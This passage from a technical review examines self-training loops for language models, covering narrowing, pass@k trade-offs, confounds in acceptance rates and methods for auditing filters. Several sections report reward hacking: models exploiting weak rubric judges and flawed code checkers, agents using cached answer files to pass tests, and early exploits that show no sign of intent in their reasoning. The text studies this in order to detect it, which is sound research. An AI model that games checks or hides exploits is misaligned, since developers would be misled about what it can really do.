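Retraining can make the damage worse, because a model that trains on an invalid item becomes more likely to generate it again. Avestimehr and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that items accepted early can crowd out valid ones the model has not yet found, and that pulling each new model back towards a fixed starting point prevents this. Doing so does not remove invalid items already accepted. I-SHEEP's results fit the theory. After three rounds, retraining the original model each round gave 54.3% on IFEval, compared with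 51.8% when training continued from the latest model, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether crowding out caused the difference.

### Training on free-running text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that has no tasks and so lacks this structure. They had OLMo-2 models write a billion tokens (words and word fragments) of ordinary text, trained the models on it, and repeated this for three rounds. The models wrote either from scratch or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

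Performance declined slightly in every setting. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The training method probably did not cause the decline, since training on a billion tokens of real text improved the smaller model and barely changed the larger one.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The smaller model generated three times as much text as needed, and the filter kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, so the acceptance rate was fixed at one third. After one round the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter. The best filter therefore prevented the small loss but produced no gain.

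Quality seems to explain the decline better than variety, which had no consistent relationship with test scores. When GPT-4o compared text that the smaller model had written from scratch with real training text, it preferred the model's text 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. That is plausible, but they tried only one kind of filter, for one round, on one model. I-SHEEP compares two filters more directly, with the same 72-billion-parameter model supplying both the perplexity scores and the explicit ratings. Its IFEval result fell from 49.2% to 45.9% over three rounds with the perplexity filter, but rose by about 6 points with the ratings. People wrote the rating prompts to specify what the model should look for, whereas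 perplexity only measures how predictable a text is.

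## Rising acceptance from narrower outputs or easier prompts

A model's acceptance rate can rise much more than its ability, even when the filter is sound and the accepted outputs are good. The model may have narrowed, meaning that it only became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Or the developer may have given it easier prompts or changed the sampling settings, either of which can raise the rate without any change in the model.

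### How single attempts improve while pass@k falls

Self-training often helps, even though a model that learns only from its own outputs can't gain information it never had. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as "sharpening". Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, so a model may rarely give a good answer even when it can. Training then shifts probability towards answers the model itself scores highly. Other researchers also use the word for training with an answer key, if it mainly makes a model give correct answers it could already reach.

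Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 easier problems and a 5% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. After training, its chances are 80% for the easier problems and 1% for the harder ones.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, before | Solved at least once, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| 16 | 82.4% | 65.9% |
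| 64 | 98.5% | 79.0% |

With a perfect filter, a developer who logged only the acceptance rate would see it rise by 16 points and miss the loss further down.

Training can make the model worse at the harder problems because they contribute so little data. With eight attempts per problem, the 60 easier problems yield about 240 correct solutions and the 40 harder ones about 16. Two thirds of the harder problems yield none. Since the model uses the same weights for every problem, training on the easier ones can make its correct solutions to the harder ones even rarer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that GRPO also learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

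### Narrowing in retraining loops

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave an early statement of the problem in *Progress or Regress?*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on existing solutions, then trained it over several rounds on its own answers. They picked out the test problems that a later version got right and the first version got wrong, and let the first version try each up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. Guessing could explain this result on CommonsenseQA, where 64 guesses among five options will almost always include the right one, but it can't explain the result for mathematics and code.

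The model's solutions also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. When Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems at five difficulty levels, the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

In *B-STaR*, Zeng and colleagues ran the process for longer, with nine rounds on MATH using the same Mistral model. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept those with the right answer. Accuracy rose by less each round, while the variety of equations in correct solutions dropped sharply. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in 32 rose at first, then fell back to around the level of a model trained only on the dataset's own solutions.

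| Training on MATH | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 32 | At least four different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Loop with answer check | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Loop with answer check and reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| *B-STaR* | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

With the answer check alone, the model found several different solutions to more problems than the baseline did, but it solved fewer problems overall. The other two rows suggest that narrowing depends on the pipeline. One adds a reward model that scores each step of the working. *B-STaR* also adjusts the sampling temperature and the pass mark every round to get enough distinct correct solutions per problem without letting in many wrong ones. Some pipelines described earlier also avoided narrowing. The game-writing model, for instance, produced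 a working game for more briefs after training than before.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much filtering could still raise accuracy in each round. Its generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, or precision minus p in the notation used here. If three of five answers are right and the filter accepts three, two of them right, the gap is 66.7% − 60% = 6.7 percentage points.

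"Mind the Gap" (Song et al., 2024) tested Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters that judged their own GSM8K answers and were retrained on the ones they accepted. The difference in accuracy between the accepted answers and all of a model's answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all sizes. After that, retraining on accepted answers could add little, regardless of how the acceptance rate changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k.

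Part of the first round's improvement came only from better formatting. The two smallest models became more accurate than the accepted answers they had trained on, because they learned to put the answer where the scoring program looked for it. Song and colleagues also suspect that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. That would be a fault in the filter, so this experiment isn't an example of narrowing alone.

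### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers have argued over this most in reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

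A correct answer after hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. Of the 25 such problems the starting model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of 23 of the 25 the trained model had solved. Making the trained model's outputs as random as the starting model's recovered only a little of what had been lost in training.

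More recent work mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes the gains from reinforcement learning to choosing among strategies that a model already has. Models that had learned only one way to reason through a type of problem stopped improving at about 50% or 60%.

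Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, and split each change in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing.** The model reaches an answer before it runs out of tokens more often.
- **Reliability.** Its finished answers are right more often.
- **Reach.** It solves problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

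Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Even that may be an overestimate, because when Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% of those successes held up.

But "sharpening" can make the change sound simpler than it is. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training had raised its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tried to get the same gain without training, by sampling in a way that favoured whole answers to which the untrained model already gave high probability, but this did not help. They then let the untrained model write, but used the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and raised accuracy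 to 18.4%. So training had changed a few of the model's choices in ways that favouring its already likely answers did not reproduce.

### *Phantom Gains* and the model that never trained

Claims about new abilities usually rest on counting the problems a model has started or stopped solving. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* that such counts easily mislead. They gave an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model the same tests as their trained models, so any change they found in it had to be measurement error.

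They first gave the untrained model 200 MATH problems twice, taking one answer each time with the randomness turned off. On the second run, 6 answers changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, mainly because the server processed many requests together, which slightly alters a model's calculations. When they sent requests one at a time, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 8% to 2%.

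More samples did not solve the problem. The untrained model made 128 attempts at each of 60 recent AIME problems and never solved 25 of them. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of those 25, once each. A common definition would count this as a 28% expansion in ability, even though the model had learned nothing. Requiring two correct answers instead of one would exclude all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the rate of false expansion was still 5.8%.

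Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. They also held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, and the test detected no gains in any of them.

This test compared three forms of self-training with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Each ran for three rounds of 256 problems. The untrained model had solved 22 of the AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

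| Training | Runs | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely or never solved problems that improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that match a majority vote | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Solutions that match the answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 1 | +1.6 | 1 |
| A stronger model's solutions | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Distillation raised accuracy much more than reinforcement learning did overall, and its advantage on these 22 hard problems was larger than its overall gain would predict. The reinforcement-learning figure is a minimum, because that model had begun to repeat itself endlessly and often ran out of space before answering.

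The untrained model never solved 10 of the 22 problems. Distillation improved 5 of these across its three runs and majority-vote training improved 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence about problems that a model rarely solves but weak evidence about problems it never solves. Whether a problem counts as never solved also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 24% chance of failing 1,408 times in a row.

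Self-training also made the model worse on some problems. On 1,163 MATH problems that the starting model sometimes solved, training on answer-checked solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had solved more often than not. Without this training, the model typically appeared to lose 8.

These were short runs on one family of models, with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues say their results don't rule out new abilities from longer self-training.

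### Evidence that training extends what a model can solve

The main opposing claim, from the 2025 project ProRL, is that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its starting model fails even with extensive sampling. But in Yang's tests of a later version, ProRL v2, the gain on physics problems at the length limit used in training came entirely from finishing more answers within that limit.

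*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle, shortening a string of letters by fixed rules. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Harder puzzles need more steps than fit within the length limit, so the model can solve them only by combining steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Since the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each shortcut was valid.

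Given 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the starting model solved 17.5% of the test puzzles and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts, mostly with valid shortcuts. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits produced a similar result.

Rejection sampling did worse in the same experiment, improving faster at first but then levelling off. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that it copies everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. This suggests that the sharpening account fits filter-and-retrain loops better than it fits reinforcement learning.

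Longer tasks may also leave more to learn. *KARL* reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a research agent scored higher with the better of two attempts than the starting model did with the best of sixteen. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference. *KARL* also cites solutions to previously unsolved prompts, but this is weaker evidence because Xu and colleagues' untrained model also solved some previously unsolved prompts.

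A little outside help can greatly extend what a model can solve. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems: 10 that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts, and 10 just beyond what it could solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. This is not self-improvement, because the teacher supplied the ideas the model was missing.

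Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. The puzzle-solving model could already apply every rule and learned only to combine them. Still, a model that solves puzzles in 16 attempts that it previously could not solve in 1,024 has improved in practical terms.

### When narrowing is worth having

Most people who ask a model a question want one good answer. For them, the model in the first example has improved a great deal, from 32% to 48%. Its former ability to solve 98.5% of problems in 64 attempts is useful only if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt. Huang and colleagues describe sharpening as a way to save computation, because the developer does the extra computation once, in training, instead of sampling many answers to every question and choosing the best.

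The gains can be broad, too. Of the 20 models that Yang tested, 16 nearly always finished within the training length limit even before training. All 16 became more reliable on physics problems, although they were trained mostly on mathematics. Learning to finish in time is also useful for a developer who has to limit the length of answers.

Narrowing does more harm inside the loop, because the next round of training depends on correct solutions. In the example, eight attempts at each of the 40 harder problems gave about 16 correct solutions before training and would give about 3 afterwards. Zeng and colleagues suggest that self-improvement stalls because of this loss of exploration.

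It may be possible to keep some of both the accuracy on single attempts and the ability to solve more problems over many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. On single attempts, it nearly matched the trained model. But the system runs two models at once, so each attempt takes more computing power.

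### A larger share of easy prompts

The acceptance rate can rise overall even while it falls on every kind of prompt. This can happen if a developer samples 8,000 outputs in both the first and fifth rounds, but most of the prompts are hard in the first round and easy in the fifth.

| Prompts | Accepted in round 1 | Accepted in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 4,500 of 6,000 (75%) |
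| Hard | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| All | 2,800 of 8,000 (35%) | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) |

The model has become worse at both kinds of prompt, yet its acceptance rate has risen by 25 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. With the first round's mix of prompts, the fifth-round model would have an acceptance rate of 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%, five points lower than in the first round.

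The prompts in a pipeline can become easier without anyone intending it. To save computing time, a developer might drop prompts on which no output has ever passed. If 300 of 1,000 prompts have no passes and the overall acceptance rate is 40%, dropping them raises the rate to 57%.

Tracking only the prompts that failed in the first round is also misleading. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, and each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, it will fail every attempt on about 430 prompts. Even if it learns nothing, it will pass about 10% of its attempts on those prompts in the next round, up from zero.

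### Temperature, thresholds and length limits

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its most probable outputs. In a simplified case, a model chooses between a right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to sum to one, so the right answer's probability becomes 0.25 / 0.38, or 66%. The acceptance rate rises by 16 points with no training. If the right answer had started at 0.3, its probability would have fallen to 24%. A lower temperature therefore helps on problems the model usually gets right and hurts on some of the others, much as narrowing does.

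A looser threshold also raises the acceptance rate. If 30% of outputs score at least 0.7 and 45% score at least 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the rate by 15 percentage points. Some of the extra outputs may be good, but the filter's error rates have changed, so the two acceptance rates are not comparable.

A longer length limit can greatly raise the acceptance rate of models that reason at length, because a filter usually rejects an unfinished answer. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better than the starting models under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the starting models scored 44% under that limit and the trained models scored 68%. When allowed about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

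Changing these settings can be good practice, but it makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. Over its nine rounds, *B-STaR* raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.1, which tends to lower acceptance, and relaxed the threshold from 0 to −0.1, which raises it. The model's improvement can therefore be measured from its test scores, but not from the change in acceptance rate between the first and last rounds.

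## Checks that separate improvement from exploitation

Each explanation for a rising acceptance rate predicts different results on measurements that the training loop doesn't make, so a developer can tell most of the explanations apart with a few extra checks. The first check needs no labels.

### Old and new model, old and new filter

The developer saves the model and the filter from an earlier round and chooses a fixed set of prompts. Both models answer every prompt the same number of times, with the same temperature and length limit, and both filters grade all the outputs. Suppose this is the result:

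| | Old filter accepts | New filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 60% | 78% |
| New model's outputs | 62% | 80% |

The pipeline grades each round's model with that round's filter, so its log would show acceptance rising from 60% to 80%. Changing only the filter adds 18 points, whichever model wrote the outputs, while changing only the model adds 2, so most of the rise is judge drift.

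The filter's contribution can differ between the old and new models' outputs. If the new filter accepted 90% of the new model's outputs instead of 80%, its contribution would be 18 points on the old outputs and 28 on the new ones. The new filter would then favor the new model's outputs, and the developer should report both figures.

The remaining 2 points may be noise. With 1,000 independent outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. Sampling the old model twice, similar to the untrained control described earlier, shows how much the figures vary by chance.

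Even if the 2 points are real, this test can't tell what they consist of. Suppose the old model was right half the time and the old filter had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives the 60%. Any of the following would give about 62%:

- Accuracy rose to 53% and the FPR stayed at 30%.
- Accuracy stayed at 50% and the FPR rose to 34%.
- Accuracy fell to 45% and the FPR rose to 39%.

The filter is the same program in all three cases, but its false positive rate can still change as the model's mistakes change, as it did for Zhou's frozen judge. To tell the three cases apart, someone has to find out which outputs are correct.

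### Auditing what the filter accepts

The next step is to test a random sample of accepted outputs with a held-out check, such as a fuller test suite or an expert's reading. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, falls from 90% to 60%. Out of every 100 outputs, the filter used to accept 45 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. Now it accepts 48 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, so wrong outputs account for 27 of the 30 extra acceptances.

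Auditing about 32 outputs per round would detect a fall that large 80% of the time. Small falls require much larger samples. If 180 of 200 sampled outputs are correct, the true precision could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with the same 80% power takes about 690 audited outputs per round.

A sample is also less informative than its size suggests if many outputs answer the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 among a checker's errors on eight answers to one problem. At that correlation, 200 outputs, eight for each of 25 prompts, carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Drawing one output per prompt avoids the problem.

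Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling can make an audit's estimate of accuracy slightly more precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped 8,000 of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. When each group's share of the sample matched its share of the answers, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 points, whereas a plain random sample would be off by about 2.8. Sampling equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups and too few to large ones. The model's confidence doesn't have to be well calibrated for this method to work, since it is only used to form the groups.

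A developer could instead spend the labels on measuring a judge model's error rates, have the judge grade everything, and correct its pass rate with the inverted formula. This rarely saves labels. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge and a model, and the method took fewer labels than checking answers directly in only 6. Their comparison favored the judge by assuming free, unlimited judging and no cost for finding enough right and wrong answers to test it on. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the method needed four times as many labels as checking directly. On a second exam, which included images, no pairing saved labels.

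The correction can also produce impossible scores. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected judge scores were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was too. A corrected score should at least come with an interval that covers uncertainty in both the test data and the labelled examples, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends.

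The most sensitive audit covers only what the filter has started to accept. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. A judge model ticked items on a checklist for each question, and the reward was the weighted share of items ticked. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly ticked items that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

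The held-out check has to measure what the developer wants, and applying the same standard more strictly may not be enough. In the runs with the strong judge, models that graded by the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but models that judged without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The checklist rewarded completeness, while the trained model's answers had become less factually correct and less concise.

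### Auditing what the filter rejects

An audit of accepted outputs measures precision, but it can't measure true accuracy, the TPR or the FPR, because all three also depend on the outputs the filter rejected. Suppose that in each round of the last example, 10% of rejected outputs are correct.

| Per 100 outputs | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 45 | 48 |
| Accepted and wrong | 5 | 32 |
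| Rejected and correct | 5 | 2 |
| Rejected and wrong | 45 | 18 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 96% |
| FPR | 10% | 64% |

The model has not improved. If 30% of the earlier rejections had been correct, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 50%, and the audit of accepted outputs would have given the same result.

Wrong rejections are often common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report that in an audit for *TinyV* (2025), 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The checker had rejected most of these because of their language, format or notation. *TinyV* also shows that the share of prompts with at least one wrong rejection grew during training, but this is weak evidence that the checker got worse, because the share is cumulative and cannot fall.

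The developer has to repeat both audits every round. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and its FPR climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That result compares two different models rather than one model during training, so it only suggests what might happen over many rounds. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting at least both error rates at the start and end of training, measured on the model's own outputs.

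### Keeping the audit set out of the loop

An audit set stops being trustworthy once its results decide what the pipeline keeps. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how quickly this happens. Their loops rewrote a model's instructions and did not retrain it:

1. A Qwen model sees its current instruction and four mistakes, and writes four new versions.
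2. Each version is scored on a selection set, which stays the same throughout.
3. The best version replaces the current one if it scores higher.
4. After 20 generations, 600 separate questions show how good the final instruction really is.

The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The best of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, and statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

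Of the five hypotheses Hu and Tang wrote down before these runs, the shrinking gap was the best supported. The gap shrank in all four settings, although in one the result just missed statistical significance. In tests of the other hypotheses, a larger selection set produced better instructions for classifying questions but not for GSM8K. Loops with 16 questions did not reliably end up worse than they started, although an earlier experiment had suggested they would. Two rules that accepted new versions more cautiously did no better than keeping whichever version scored highest. One of these rules required the winner to win again on fresh questions from the other half of the set.

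Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used removed the average overestimate, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. The typical error was 10.7 points with 16 questions and 4.4 with 128. Detecting a gain of two or three points would take several hundred questions.

In a retraining loop, an audit set tends to overstate accuracy if developers also use it to choose a checkpoint, a pass mark or a stopping point. Suppose eight checkpoints are all 80% accurate and the developer scores each on its own 200 questions. The highest of the eight scores will be about 84% on average. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing with one set and reporting results from another.

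### When training and held-out pass rates diverge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running agents that rewrite their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. The system splits each set of test cases once, at the start, into training and held-out cases, and the component that proposes changes has no access to the held-out cases. The system raises a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones.

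The rule is sensible, but it needs far more cases than Wahi usually had. Most held-out sets contained four to eight cases, so one case changed the score by 12 to 25 points. In the best example, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which Wahi treats as evidence of real generalisation. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the result by one case. Larger sets give false alarms too. If a model truly improves from 70% to 72% and is tested on a fresh set of 200 questions each time, its measured score will fail to rise about a third of the time.

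The warning also misses exploitation if the same filter grades both sets. One of Wahi's optimisers learned to fill its explanations with terms that the judge favoured. Its pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its ability to find defects did not change. Wahi suggests that held-out cases catch the worst of this, but a phrase that raises the judge's score on training cases should also raise it on new ones. New prompts expose memorisation, but the developer needs a different check to detect exploitation.

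Wahi also uses test cases that no honest agent can pass, an idea that came from an accident. Agents had found files with cached answers and passed all 47 cases in one set, but they passed only 68.1% in a sealed environment. The answer key for one case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so passing that case revealed the cheating. A retraining pipeline could likewise include a few prompts with deliberately wrong answers in the key, as long as it kept the resulting outputs out of the training set. This check takes almost no effort, but it mainly detects leaked answers.

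### Estimating an exploit before it appears

All these checks detect exploitation after it has begun. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to see it coming. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on coding problems whose checkers had known flaws, and saved copies along the way. To estimate how likely each copy was to exploit other kinds of flaw, they used a method called importance sampling:

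1. They train a second copy of the original model to write exploits with no reasoning first.
2. When this copy is then allowed to reason, its reasoning tends to lead towards an exploit. The researchers save the first few words.
3. The model under study continues from those words, and a program counts how often it ends in an exploit.
4. The researchers scale each success down according to how unlikely the model was to write that opening unprompted.

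The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, when the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The trend was much more informative. The slope of the estimate over just the first three checkpoints ranked every kind of exploit that later exceeded 10% above every kind that did not.

The method's perfect score came from an easy test with six positive cases and ten negative ones, and eight of the negatives came from models that never trained on exploits. The researchers also trained the model on exploits directly, so nobody knows whether the method works in a loop where exploits arise by selection, or for flaws the developer has not thought of.

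Of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5% contained no words that would suggest intent, such as "bypass" or "cheat". They looked like ordinary bad code that happened to pass. By a later checkpoint, only 16.7% lacked such words. A developer who searches the model's reasoning for signs of cheating will therefore miss most of the early exploits, which selection then multiplies.

### What each explanation looks like

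Here, held-out accuracy means accuracy on new prompts, measured by a trusted check with fixed sampling settings. Each row assumes only one thing is happening.

| Explanation | Acceptance rate | Held-out accuracy | Precision | Variety | Pass@k, large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Rises under the old filter too | Rises | Holds or rises | Holds | Rises |
| Filter exploitation | Rises under the old filter too | Flat or falls | Falls | Often falls | Flat or falls |
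| Judge drift | Rises only under the new filter | Flat | Usually falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Memorised prompts | Rises only on repeated prompts | Flat | Holds or rises | Falls on repeated prompts | Flat |
| Narrowing | Rises | Rises, mostly on easier problems | Holds or rises | Falls | Flat or falls |
| Easier prompts | Rises, but not on a fixed set | Flat | Holds or rises | Unchanged on a fixed set | Unchanged |
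| Format the filter recognises | Rises | Flat | Holds or rises | May fall | Flat |

Precision is the most useful check for distinguishing exploitation and drift from the other explanations, and the old filter then distinguishes exploitation from drift. Real runs often combine several of these. For example, a model can become more accurate while also making more of the errors that the filter always accepts, so held-out accuracy and the false-positive rate rise together. A looser pass mark looks like judge drift, but the developer should know if the pass mark has changed.

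### When no trusted check exists

For research proofs or long essays, the only reliable check may be an expert with little time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out how many outputs the expert must read for each valid one that the filter lets through:

1 + (1 − p) · FPR / (p · TPR)

If 5% of outputs are valid, an expert without a filter reads 20 outputs for each valid one. A filter that accepts 95% of valid outputs and 30% of invalid ones reduces this to 7. Tightening the filter until it accepts 15% of invalid outputs reduces it only to 5.75 and loses 40% of the valid ones. Nie and colleagues therefore fix the share of valid outputs they are willing to lose, then reject as many invalid ones as they can.

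Their own filter uses one model call to search a solution for possible errors and another to decide whether each error is real and serious. With losses limited to 5%, it left 52% fewer invalid solutions to review on one set of competition problems, and 34% fewer on a set of research problems, than having the same model vote repeatedly on whole solutions. They set the pass mark using known answers, so a developer without any would first need experts to label some outputs.

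A second judge is the usual substitute for an expert. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and checks whether their scores diverge. A judge that always overestimates scores by the same amount can't make them diverge. A judge that accepts a fixed share of wrong answers overestimates less as the model improves and more as it gets worse. Agreement between the judges is weak evidence against exploitation, because answers that fool one judge often fool others.

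Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in view, and they measure how much the answers' probability under the model falls when the checklist is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the checklist without seeing it. In four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the score from their panel of stronger models, while the weak judges' scores kept rising until the end or close to it. The signal's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, but any two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly. The signal may help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't show that answers are correct.

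### What each response costs

The easiest response is to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. On an outside medical test, Mahmoud and colleagues' model with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Stopping at the peak would have kept the full gain and avoided over half the training. The drawback is losing any improvement that later rounds might have added under a better filter.

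Recalibrating means measuring the error rates again and correcting the acceptance rate. Auditing 690 outputs at five minutes each takes a reviewer about 57 hours, and the rejected outputs need an audit too. Automated checks can also use a lot of compute. In one of Wahi's runs, testing a change used 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for proposing and reviewing it. Recalibration corrects only the measurement, so the model keeps training on the same bad outputs.

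Replacing the filter addresses the cause, but the gains are often small. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that added a model to check what a simple rule rejected. This improved results by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. *TinyV* reports a slightly larger gain from a small model that added 6% to the time per step. In another study, a far more accurate checker improved results by only 0.8 points. Repairing the worst cases can be more efficient. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, fixing the 18 leakiest test suites would have removed about half of the wrong passes. After any replacement, the developer has to regrade old outputs with the new filter before comparing rounds.

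The number of known answers needed to keep training stable varies widely. Mixing them into 10% of prompts was enough for one self-judging loop. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random. The hardest case is a flaw that the model has already learned to trigger. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on every tenth step, stalled training recovered slowly. Preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
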